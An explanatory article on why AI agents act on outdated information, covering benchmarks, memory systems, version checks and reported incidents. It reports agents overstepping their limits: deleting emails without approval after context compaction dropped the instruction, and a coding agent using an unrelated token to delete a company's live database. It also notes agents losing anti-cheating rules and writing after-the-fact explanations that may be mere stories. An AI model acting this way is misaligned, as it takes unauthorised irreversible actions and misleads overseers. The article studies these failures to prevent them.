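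They also estimated which year models treat as the present, using two methods. In the first, they asked the model directly. In the second, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of the next word being a past verb like "was" with that of a present or future one like "will". They took the first year for which the past verb was less likely as the model's implied present. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the training cutoff.

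When the prompt stated a different year, the model's direct answer changed to match 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. The models were small and open, and choosing a verb is very different from office work. Still, the result suggests that putting today's date in the prompt doesn't bring everything else in the weights up to date.

Outdated weights are easier to measure in programming. Programs call functions from libraries, collections of ready-made code, and new versions of a library add, change and remove functions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had not. Stating the version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but including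 the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

The training cutoff doesn't fully explain these errors. Models did worst on the newest versions, but Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to each model's cutoff did not account for this. Training mixes code written for many versions, and the models' most common error was to pick a real function from the right library, but the wrong one for the task. A later cutoff may therefore solve only part of the problem, although newer models did narrow the gap.

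The models answered in one step, without tools or extended reasoning, so they weren't working as agents. An agent could read the documentation, or run the code and get an error message. But Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up only when it has a sign of a gap in its knowledge, and a call to an outdated function often runs without error.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) gives an idea of how much outdated code can pass unnoticed. Each of its tasks had both a current function and a deprecated one. A deprecated function still works, but the library's maintainers no longer recommend it. The baseline system passed 30.49% of the tasks, or 21.95% when the researchers counted only solutions that used current functions. So about 28% of the working code relied on functions that a later version may remove.

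### Checking the date without using it

An agent can get today's date from a clock tool or its prompt but may not act on it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes say to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can check a clock, but its notes don't record whether the user went to the check-up. A good answer treats the check-up date as past and doesn't assume that the user went or missed it.

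Four of the five models showed their reasoning. These four checked the clock in 105 of the 112 conversations that took place after the event and gave no date. The researchers combined these with conversations in which they supplied the date, and analysed 346 answers. For 342 of them, the reasoning included a statement that the event was over. Yet 120 answers still treated the event as upcoming, including 116 that came right after such a statement.

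DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 58 of the 116 contradictory answers, Qwen3.5-397B produced 53, hy3 produced five, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. The error disappeared when the researchers told the models explicitly that the date had passed, so the models could use that fact when it was prominent enough.

The mistake may have arisen partly because the notes also included the user's old plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing "tomorrow". If a model takes "tonight" to mean this evening, the whole plan seems current again. A longer absence didn't reduce the errors. When the researchers inserted the clock's result themselves, 18 of 93 answers were wrong after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

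### Observations that no longer match their source

In those tests, the context contained the date that should have changed the answer. Often nothing in the context shows that anything has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian give a formal definition of this case. Let oᵢ be the observation that an agent recorded when it read a resource R, such as a file or a table, at step i. Let Cⱼ be the context at a later step j, and let readⱼ(R) be what the agent would get if it read R again at that step. The observation is stale at step j if

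oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

In their example, an agent maintains the code for an online shop and reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a customer's order comes to 60, the agent says it doesn't qualify for free shipping, because the agent's context still contains the old threshold.

By this definition, an observation becomes stale when its source changes, which may happen within two seconds or take more than a week. A current observation can also mislead an agent. When the office agent picked the wrong table, its list of table names was still accurate, so a second look would have returned the same names.

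A stale observation doesn't always cause a mistake. If someone corrects a typo elsewhere in the settings file, the agent's copy is stale but its answer about shipping is still right. Liu, Fang and Qian therefore count a failure only when the agent treats a stale observation as current and its output contradicts the source.

They measured such failures with 40 questions that an agent had to answer from a set of files. At first, the files contained a false version of at least one key sentence. As soon as the agent had read it, the benchmark restored the true version without telling the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three got every question right when the files didn't change. (The researchers built the test for Concord, a system that repairs stale observations.)

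The benchmark timed each change to do the most harm, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work. The figures may also overstate the models' ability, because the questions came from a dataset based on Wikipedia, and a model may sometimes have recognised a false sentence because it had learned the true fact in training.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even if an agent rereads a source just before it acts, the source can change between the reading and the action. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it as a case where one step reads the state of something, and someone or something changes that state before a later step relies on it.

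*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the problem in agents that use a web browser. The agent captures the page, but the page can change before the agent clicks, while the model is interpreting the capture and choosing an action. The browser handles the agent's clicks and typing like any other input, and provides no way to combine checking the page and clicking into one indivisible step. Both papers are mainly about attackers who exploit this gap, but an ordinary update can cause the same error.

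The gap may last only seconds if the agent acts at once, but it lasts much longer if the agent waits for a person. Suppose each of the 412 closed accounts has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reopening on any given day. If the manager takes a day to approve the list, there is about an 8% chance that at least one account reopens before the deletion. Approval helps catch a misreading, but a longer wait makes the approved list more likely to be out of date.

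### When an old value wins over a new one

Rereading a source puts the new value in the context, but the old one usually stays there too. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) examines how models handle this. If a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean, for example, a model may later still give the preference as gluten-free. The researchers call this error stale binding, and it differs from the free-shipping error because the model has already received the update.

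In the simplest test, the prompt repeatedly changed one variable's value, and the model had to report the latest one. The model made almost no mistakes on equally long prompts without these updates, so length alone didn't cause the failures.

To find out whether the models had lost the new value, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal state. They also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier part of the text influences the next word. The findings cover different models:

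| Finding | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly return an old value | Qwen2.5-7B | 331 of 333 errors |
| Old values persist even with brief reasoning (256 old values) | GPT-4o | 32 of 36 prompts; none for GPT-5 or Gemini |
| A probe can still recover the new value when the answer is old | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Average probability of 84.8% and 82.2% for the new value |
| Updates shift attention towards old values | Five open models | Also happens when the answer is right |
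| Old values get a larger share of attention when the answer is wrong | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 points larger; no clear difference in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Removing the parts of the model that favour old values corrects errors | Pythia-160M | 38.4% corrected, compared with 8.7% for random parts |
| Errors about the current state after 2,048 logged operations | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 and 18 of 40 answers correct |

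In the small open models, the new value is still available but the model doesn't select it. The evidence that attention causes this is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-160M, because the researchers changed parts of these models and observed the effect on the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention shifted towards old values by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong, so the shift alone doesn't explain the model's errors.

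The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a different kind of test. In one of the logs, parcels move repeatedly between 16 slots, and the model has to work out which parcel is in a given slot at the end. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt stated the final positions. They may have failed because they lost track of a long calculation rather than because they favoured old values. The researchers couldn't examine attention in these closed models to find out which.

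Guo and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to explain how old values can win by sheer number. Attention gives each value a weight proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the value's score and T is a constant. If the current value scores Δ higher than each of k old values, the model selects it with probability

1 / (1 + k × e^(−Δ/T)).

If Δ/T is 2, this is 88% with one old value, 48% with eight and 10% with 64, even though the current value's score never changes. An agent that checks the same record every few minutes accumulates old values in this way. However, real models have many layers and can learn to track order. GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors in the simple test, even with 256 old values.

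### Memories that events have overtaken

A fact in an agent's memory can go out of date even if nobody states the new value. For example, a user who has moved house may mention the new flat without saying that the old address is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for such implicit conflicts, in which a later message invalidates an earlier memory but no message explicitly corrects it.

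In the simpler type, both messages are about the same thing. For example, a user says early on that they live in Seattle, but later writes about connecting the utilities at a new flat in Portland. In the harder type, a change in one thing invalidates a memory about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, and the agent has to infer that it should no longer suggest cycling routes.

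The benchmark has 400 scenarios, within conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and tests each one in three ways:

- State resolution asks directly about the old belief, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- Implicit policy adaptation makes an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as a commute plan for this week.

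The best score by an existing model was 55.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. (A prototype that the researchers built to revise old memories as new information arrives reached 68.0%.) Gemini's results varied widely across the tests:

| Test | Change concerns the same thing | Change concerns something else |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | 92% | 69% |
| Premise resistance | 30% | 14% |
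| Implicit policy adaptation | 71% | 55% |

Gemini could usually tell that a memory was out of date when asked, but it seldom objected when a request assumed that nothing had changed. This is a serious weakness for an office agent, because people's requests often contain outdated assumptions. A manager who asks the agent to email a supplier's usual contact may not know that the contact left last month.

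Adding a separate memory system helped little. Most existing systems scored below 10%, although they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. The best of them, LightMem, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases on the first two tests. But when a new message arrived and LightMem found the related old entry, it classified the entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one, a user accustomed to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved away, but a reasonable person might think the user was on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario, but an agent that dropped a memory on such weak evidence would make other mistakes. Some changes are also temporary. The cyclist's leg will heal, so the agent should set the memory of the commute aside for a while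 without deleting it.

An explicit correction isn't always enough either. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered facts from a memory store and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the four were the latest answer and three unrelated facts, both models got all 74 questions right. When the researchers replaced one unrelated fact with the obsolete answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the obsolete answer.

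In a separate test with the smaller model, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the amount of retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the latest fact was always included. But the benchmark's updates are often false. One names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, after an earlier entry correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The model's training therefore supports the obsolete answer, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of an old memory. A real update, such as a customer's new address, usually wouldn't contradict anything the model learned in training.

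Written rules also go out of date when the work around them changes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, calls this drift. It was the most common type of problem in the study's records, at 40.7%, and a single check by a language model missed half of it. The study covers rules for one coding setup, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

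A long run can fill the model's context. Many harnesses then have a model summarise the history and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary may leave out a standing instruction, such as a request not to delete anything without approval.

Losing an instruction can look like having outdated knowledge. But a lost instruction still applies and is missing from the context, whereas a stale observation stays in the context after it stops being true. Nothing outside the agent has changed when an instruction is lost, so monitoring the database for changes wouldn't reveal the loss, and rereading the database wouldn't recover what the manager typed.

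In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent went on to make unauthorised deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was a major cause but not the only one. Across their wider tests, which mostly used small open models, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

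Stronger models keep more instructions, but they tend to lose the same kinds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The first summary after each set of instructions dropped 19% of them overall, including 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, but a warning to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

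Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary builds on the last. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the agents' summaries had lost an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth, even though the agents were prompted to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. For the models with the largest contexts, compacting more often had little effect on task scores, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not notice that the rules were gone. The study doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the cheating Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction.

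Some harnesses protect the original instruction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) carries it forward word for word and shortens only the later history, but this doesn't protect instructions the user adds later. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, has instructions to keep goals and constraints in its summaries but drop the old positions of buttons and fields, which are likely to be stale.

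### The frame problem

Deciding which information still holds after something happens is one of the oldest problems in AI. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* and called it the frame problem. They found that a program reasoning in formal logic about the effects of actions had to be given what each action left unchanged as well as what it changed. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

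With n actions and m facts, a full description could need up to n × m statements of this kind. A description for an office agent with 40 tools and 500 facts in its context could need up to 20,000, nearly all of them obvious to a person.

The usual shortcut is to assume that a fact still holds unless there is reason to think it has changed. Agents built on language models often behave as if they assumed this, because an old observation stays in the context until something removes it. The assumption is usually right, and an agent could hardly work without it.

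An agent's knowledge can go out of date when the agent knows about an event but misses one of its consequences, as with the cyclist's broken leg. Researchers in logic call this the ramification problem. A more capable model may handle it better, since the event is already in the context and the model only has to infer the consequence.

Better inference helps much less when the agent doesn't know that an event has happened. The program in the telephone example has a description of every action that matters, but an office agent has no description of what its colleagues are doing. A clerk can reopen an account without leaving any trace in the agent's context. The agent can find out only by checking the account again, and it can't recheck all 500 facts before every action.

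## How agents can keep their knowledge current

Before an agent acts, it has to decide which information to check again. That depends on how often the source changes, how long ago the agent last read it and how much harm an outdated value would do.

### When to read something again

Suppose a source changes at random, r times an hour on average. The probability that a reading taken t hours ago is stale is then

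1 − e^(−rt).

If the source changes once in ten hours on average, r is 0.1 and a one-hour-old reading is stale 9.5% of the time. Let L be the loss from acting on a stale value and c the cost of reading the source again. The agent should reread when

(1 − e^(−rt)) × L > c.

Suppose that rereading a record is equivalent to losing 12 seconds of the office manager's time. If the agent is putting a value from the record into a routine report, and a mistake would take someone a minute to correct, the expected loss from using an hour-old value is about six seconds, so the agent should use it. If the agent is about to delete a record, and a mistake would take 200 minutes to repair, the expected loss from relying on an hour-old reading is 19 minutes, so the agent should read the record again first. The agent can rely on a reading for over two hours when writing the report, but for only 36 seconds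 before the deletion.

An agent may need to reread even a source that changes slowly. If each of the 412 accounts on Tuesday's list has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reopening on a given day, the list changes about once every 12 days. With the same costs, the agent should reread the list before deleting anything if its copy is more than about 17 minutes old. The manager took a day to approve the list, so the agent needed to reread it.

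The agent usually has to guess the rate r, perhaps from the dates of earlier changes, and r isn't constant, since customer records change mostly during office hours. The rule also counts every change as harmful, although many, such as a corrected phone number, don't affect the task.

Some services let agents reread information using very few resources. GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API*, a guide for programs that use the code-hosting site, describes a request that includes a tag from the previous reading. If nothing has changed, GitHub sends a short "not modified" reply, which doesn't count towards the program's main usage limit. The guide also recommends asking for less data, because a smaller response changes less often. Better still, a program can subscribe to notifications of changes instead of asking repeatedly.

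### Checking and writing in one step

Rereading just before a write shortens the time between checking and acting, but another program can still make a change in between. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen operations on a real database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and revoking someone's access. They deliberately had another program make a change between the check and the write. With rereading, 45.5% of trials led to an unsafe write, the same as with no check at all.

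Such collisions are much rarer in ordinary use. If a source changes once in ten hours and the agent writes five seconds after rereading it, the chance that it changed in between is about 1 in 7,200. A firm might accept that risk for one deletion, but not if its agents make thousands of changes a day.

A version check closes the gap. The database gives each record a version number and raises it whenever the record changes. In the case of the returning customer, it would work like this:

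1. On Tuesday, the agent reads the customer's account. The database returns the status "closed" and version 17, and the harness stores the number.
2. Overnight, the customer places an order and the sales team reopens the account. The database raises the version to 18.
3. On Wednesday, the manager approves the list and the agent calls the deletion tool. The harness adds a condition, which is to delete the account only if its version is still 17.
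4. The database compares the numbers, finds that they differ and refuses the deletion.
5. The agent reads the account again, sees that it is open and takes it off the list.

The database compares the versions and deletes the record in one indivisible operation, so no other change can happen in between. The other 411 deletions can still go ahead because each account has its own version.

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has a standard form for such requests, called If-Match. Conditional requests can prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's change, according to the 2014 specification edited by Fielding. But servers don't have to support If-Match, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list, and support varies widely.

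Amazon's S3 storage service supports conditional deletes. According to AWS's *How to perform conditional deletes*, a request can include the tag of the file that the program read, and S3 rejects the deletion if the tag no longer matches. If the program sends an asterisk instead, S3 checks only that the file exists, which wouldn't protect a file that someone has just edited. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) announced that the storage owner can require every deletion request to include a condition. The protection then no longer depends on each agent's harness being set up to request it.

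GitHub doesn't support conditional writes or deletions unless a function's documentation lists an exception. Salesforce supports If-Match only for account records and doesn't support conditions on deletions, according to its *Conditional Request Headers*. If the office kept its customers in Salesforce, the agent could make an account update conditional on the account's version, but couldn't do the same for the deletion.

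An agent that works through a web browser can't use a version check, because the browser can't check the page and click in a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes checking the page for relevant changes immediately before the click, which reduces the risk of acting on stale information but doesn't remove it. Email has the same problem, because a mail server can't make sending a message conditional on a customer's account still being closed.

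### Changes that don't matter

A version check can't distinguish a reopened account from a corrected phone number, since both raise the version number. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared it with a check on the conditions that make an action safe. In their example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for wider use. This is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation, is intact and hasn't already been promoted, and the firm's policy allows the promotion. An auditor's note on the record and a failed new validation both change the version, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

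Both checks prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had specified. The version check also blocked 80% of the harmless changes, while the check on safety conditions blocked none. The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes in the test, and a blocked agent can usually reread and try again.

A more serious weakness of checking conditions is that someone has to list them all. The researchers added five hazards that their list didn't cover, and all five got past the check. If the office's conditions for deletion were "closed for more than seven years" and "no unpaid invoices", the database would delete an account that the firm's lawyer had ordered everyone to keep. If the lawyer's order was recorded on the account after the agent read it, a version check would stop the deletion even if nobody had anticipated such an order. Some needless refusals are therefore acceptable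 for permanent deletions. Checking conditions is better suited to frequent, reversible changes.

The harness should supply the version number, because a model may get it wrong. If a model writes 18 instead of 17 and someone's change has just raised the version to 18, the check passes and the unsafe write goes through. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. When the models wrote the number themselves, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness supplied its stored number for the same proposals.

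### Repairing the context

Version checks protect writes, but an agent can also give a wrong answer without writing anything, as with the outdated free-shipping threshold. Concord, the system that Liu, Fang and Qian built, addresses this by treating tool results in the context as copies that need updating. It works in three steps.

First, Concord records each observation's source, the version of that source and the part the agent read, then watches the source for changes. When a file changes, Concord looks up every observation that came from it and checks whether the edit overlaps with what the agent read, so it ignores a corrected typo elsewhere in the file.

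In the last step, Concord can replace the stale observation with the new text, attach a warning to it, stop sending it to the model, or force the agent to read the source again. The tested version replaced the old text if the change was small, but removed it and required a new reading if the change was large.

The test used the 40 questions described earlier, in which a file changed as soon as the agent had read it. The researchers compared Concord with doing nothing, with an alert that a file had been modified, and with a forced comparison, in which the agent couldn't answer until it had seen the old and new text side by side.

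| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 590,000 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 610,000 |
| Forced comparison | 36 | 31 | 38 | 1,079,000 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 503,000 |

The alert helped mainly when the agent responded by rereading a file. With GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, but in only 6 of the other 22. Telling a model that something has changed is therefore much less reliable than giving it the new value.

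Even with a perfect score on 40 questions, the true failure rate could be up to about 7%. The test also covered only local files and artificial changes. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's changes in another program. Extending it to databases and web services would require a separate connection to each type of source, and some services offer no notifications.

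Concord also doesn't revise conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the agent has written "orders of 60 pay for shipping" in its plan, correcting the threshold in the context leaves that sentence in place.

### Expiry dates and periods of validity

The simplest way to keep an agent's memory current is to give each note an expiry date, after which the agent must check the fact before using it. The formula for staleness can help set the date. If suppliers change their contact person once every two years on average, and the firm accepts a 5% chance that a stored name is out of date, the note should expire after about 37 days.

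However, most of the names will still be right when they expire after 37 days, and a few will have changed the day after the agent saved them. *FadeMem* (2026) instead reduces a memory's weight when newer information contradicts it. A language model compares the two, and the older memory loses more weight the greater the difference in age, up to a limit. So a year-old address loses a lot of weight when the user gives a new one, but an address that the user mistyped an hour ago loses very little when they correct it.

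Agents can also record when each fact was true. The agent keeps both "lived in Sydney until March" and "has lived in San Francisco since March", and uses whichever fits the question. If it overwrote the first note, it could still recommend a restaurant for tonight, but it couldn't work out which city's tax rules applied in February.

### Withdrawing what depended on an old fact

After an agent corrects a fact, its memory may still contain other notes that relied on the old version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that records these dependencies. In one of their examples, an agent notes that a hotel has rooms, concludes that it suits the user, and decides to recommend it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out.

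PACMI uses a language model to find the memory that the new evidence directly replaces, and marks it as superseded. It then follows the recorded links and marks the conclusion that relied on the old fact as "needs verification" and the decision based on that conclusion as "historical only". PACMI doesn't delete any notes, so the agent can still explain why it recommended the hotel last week. Before the agent answers, a separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the user's question.

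The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one based on an outdated assumption. PACMI got 3 of the 300 questions wrong (99% correct), while the best alternative got 29 wrong (90% correct). The whole difference came from the questions with outdated assumptions, which models also handled badly in STALE.

Following the links contributed less than the headline result suggests. When the researchers turned that part off, errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). Turning off the check for outdated assumptions raised errors to 50. Each case had only six old memories, and the agent usually received most of them along with the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without any labels. Following links might matter more with thousands of memories.

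The researchers supplied the links themselves, which is a bigger problem for real use. Each time an office agent saved a note, it would have to record which earlier facts the note relied on. If it missed a link, PACMI would leave the dependent note active.

Having a model rewrite old memories in place was the only clearly harmful method in the study. With this method, the system answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because the rewriting had destroyed the old values.

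### Truth maintenance and belief revision

Wang, Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system. Doyle's program stored each belief with its justifications, the beliefs that supported it. When a justification failed, the program withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, then any beliefs that depended on those. It kept any belief that had another sound justification.

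PACMI is more cautious on this last point. If a note relies on two facts and one of them changes, PACMI marks the note for verification even if the other fact is enough to support it. For a planned deletion, that means one extra check. In a large memory, it could mean many unnecessary checks, but the benchmark had no cases that would show this.

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out formal rules for belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. A central principle is to give up as few existing beliefs as possible. An agent that learns that a customer's account has reopened should stop believing that it can delete the account, but has no reason to doubt the customer's address.

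The principle doesn't always determine which belief to give up. Suppose the agent believes that an account is closed and that closed accounts can't place orders, and then sees a new order from that account. Dropping either belief would make its beliefs consistent again, so the agent needs some idea of which is more likely to be wrong, or it can check the account.

### What retrieval fixes in the weights

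Developers can't retrain a model every time a fact changes, so agents use retrieval, which means finding current documents and adding them to the context. Retrieval works well for supplying facts from after the training cutoff, and it can also override facts the model learned in training. In tests by Poikarayil and colleagues, models accepted even updates that contradicted common knowledge, as long as the context didn't also contain the obsolete version.

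However, an agent that searches for a programming library's documentation can easily retrieve both old and current versions, because pages for old versions stay online for years. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems retire superseded facts or mark them as inactive. A search tool could similarly filter results by version or date.

Retrieval has other limits. The agent won't search unless it suspects that its knowledge is out of date. The search index may be weeks old, and the information on a retrieved page can go out of date after the agent reads it.

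### Should models notice staleness, or should software track it?

People check a train timetable again after a day but don't look up the radius of the Earth twice. If models had the same judgment, agents would need less special software. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which some time had passed since the last tool call. People had judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer with the information it already had.

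The score averaged a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing would give 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often in both kinds of case. They also called tools more as conversations grew longer, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

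A one-line reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, and training small open models on such cases produced large gains. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, also found that training can help. A small model learned to keep facts current in a short set of notes that it rewrote after each conversation. Its accuracy on real conversations rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, but this was a single training run, and the gain was only six questions out of 78. A much stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored 92% when it had the conversations in its context and 77% when it had only its notes. The notes could hold just 300 characters, and in some errors the fact had disappeared from them, so part of this gap comes from missing facts rather than outdated ones. Patel, who works at a company that builds AI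 memory, also cites OpenAI's figures for its own memory system, which updated outdated information correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

Training can't help a model notice a change that leaves no trace in its context. In the simulated version of Zheng and colleagues' test, Gemma models with 8 billion and 31 billion parameters both acted unsafely in 41.7% of cases when nothing checked their writes. Models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones. A better-trained model might have asked for another reading, but it would still have needed a version check to be sure that nothing changed between that reading and the write.

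Software can detect that a record has changed, but it can't easily infer that a broken leg rules out cycling to work. It also needs a connection to every source, which is especially burdensome for a general-purpose agent.

The case for relying on software is therefore strongest when an agent writes to a system that supports version checks, especially if nobody can undo the write. Models have to do more where a change has indirect consequences, or where the source offers neither versions nor notifications. Neither software nor models can detect a fact that nobody has recorded. If the returning customer has told a salesperson that they plan to order again, but nobody has entered it, the account will still be closed at version 17, so the version check will pass and the agent will delete the account.

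## What reported incidents show about the three failures together

Experiments usually test one failure at a time, but a real loss can involve several. Public accounts of six incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 are detailed enough to reconstruct at least part of what happened.

The commands an agent ran, the permissions it had and the instructions it received are better evidence of what caused a loss than the agent's own explanation. Many users ask for an explanation after a loss, and the answer can read like a confession, but the model writes it afterwards from the text in its context and may just be producing a plausible story.

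### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked.

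On Windows, a command to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. The agent gave the first file the name of the missing folder, then gave each later file the same name, overwriting the previous one until only the last file was left. Each move would have appeared to succeed, so the agent had no obvious reason to stop. Gupta discovered the loss when he couldn't find the new folder, and the agent failed to recover the files.

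The request was clear, and the agent could have discovered its mistake by listing the folder's contents. The evidence is also better than usual, because AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what Gupta presents as a log of the whole session. The explanation of the overwriting is less certain. Gupta warns that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and wrote the analysis with the help of AI, in a passage that a reader quotes on frontpage, a copy of the forum Hacker News.

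*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a bug report on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, describes a similar loss. The agent wrote a renaming script that didn't suit the command-line program running it, and files overwrote each other. The agent didn't check for duplicate names beforehand or count the files afterwards. The user stresses that the request was straightforward.

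### From a test task to the live database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

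To do this, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions on Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation, so a single call deleted the volume and the agent had no later chance to notice the mistake in time.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the data from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

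The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible, but it is also an obvious explanation for a model to give afterwards, so what the agent actually assumed is unknown. Crane's account doesn't support the automated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which blames a misinterpretation of the task. The agent seems to have interpreted the task correctly, but when it ran into an obstacle, it took a step that nobody had authorised.

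Crane also argues that the agent broke an explicit safety rule, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover a cloud database, but a careful engineer would have understood its purpose.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict what a token was allowed to do. Crane writes that they couldn't. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says they could limit a token to one project or environment, but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear. Such a limit might not have been enough. If the token had to manage web addresses in the live environment, limiting it to that environment could still have let the agent delete the database there. A token that allowed only changes to web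 addresses would have prevented the loss.

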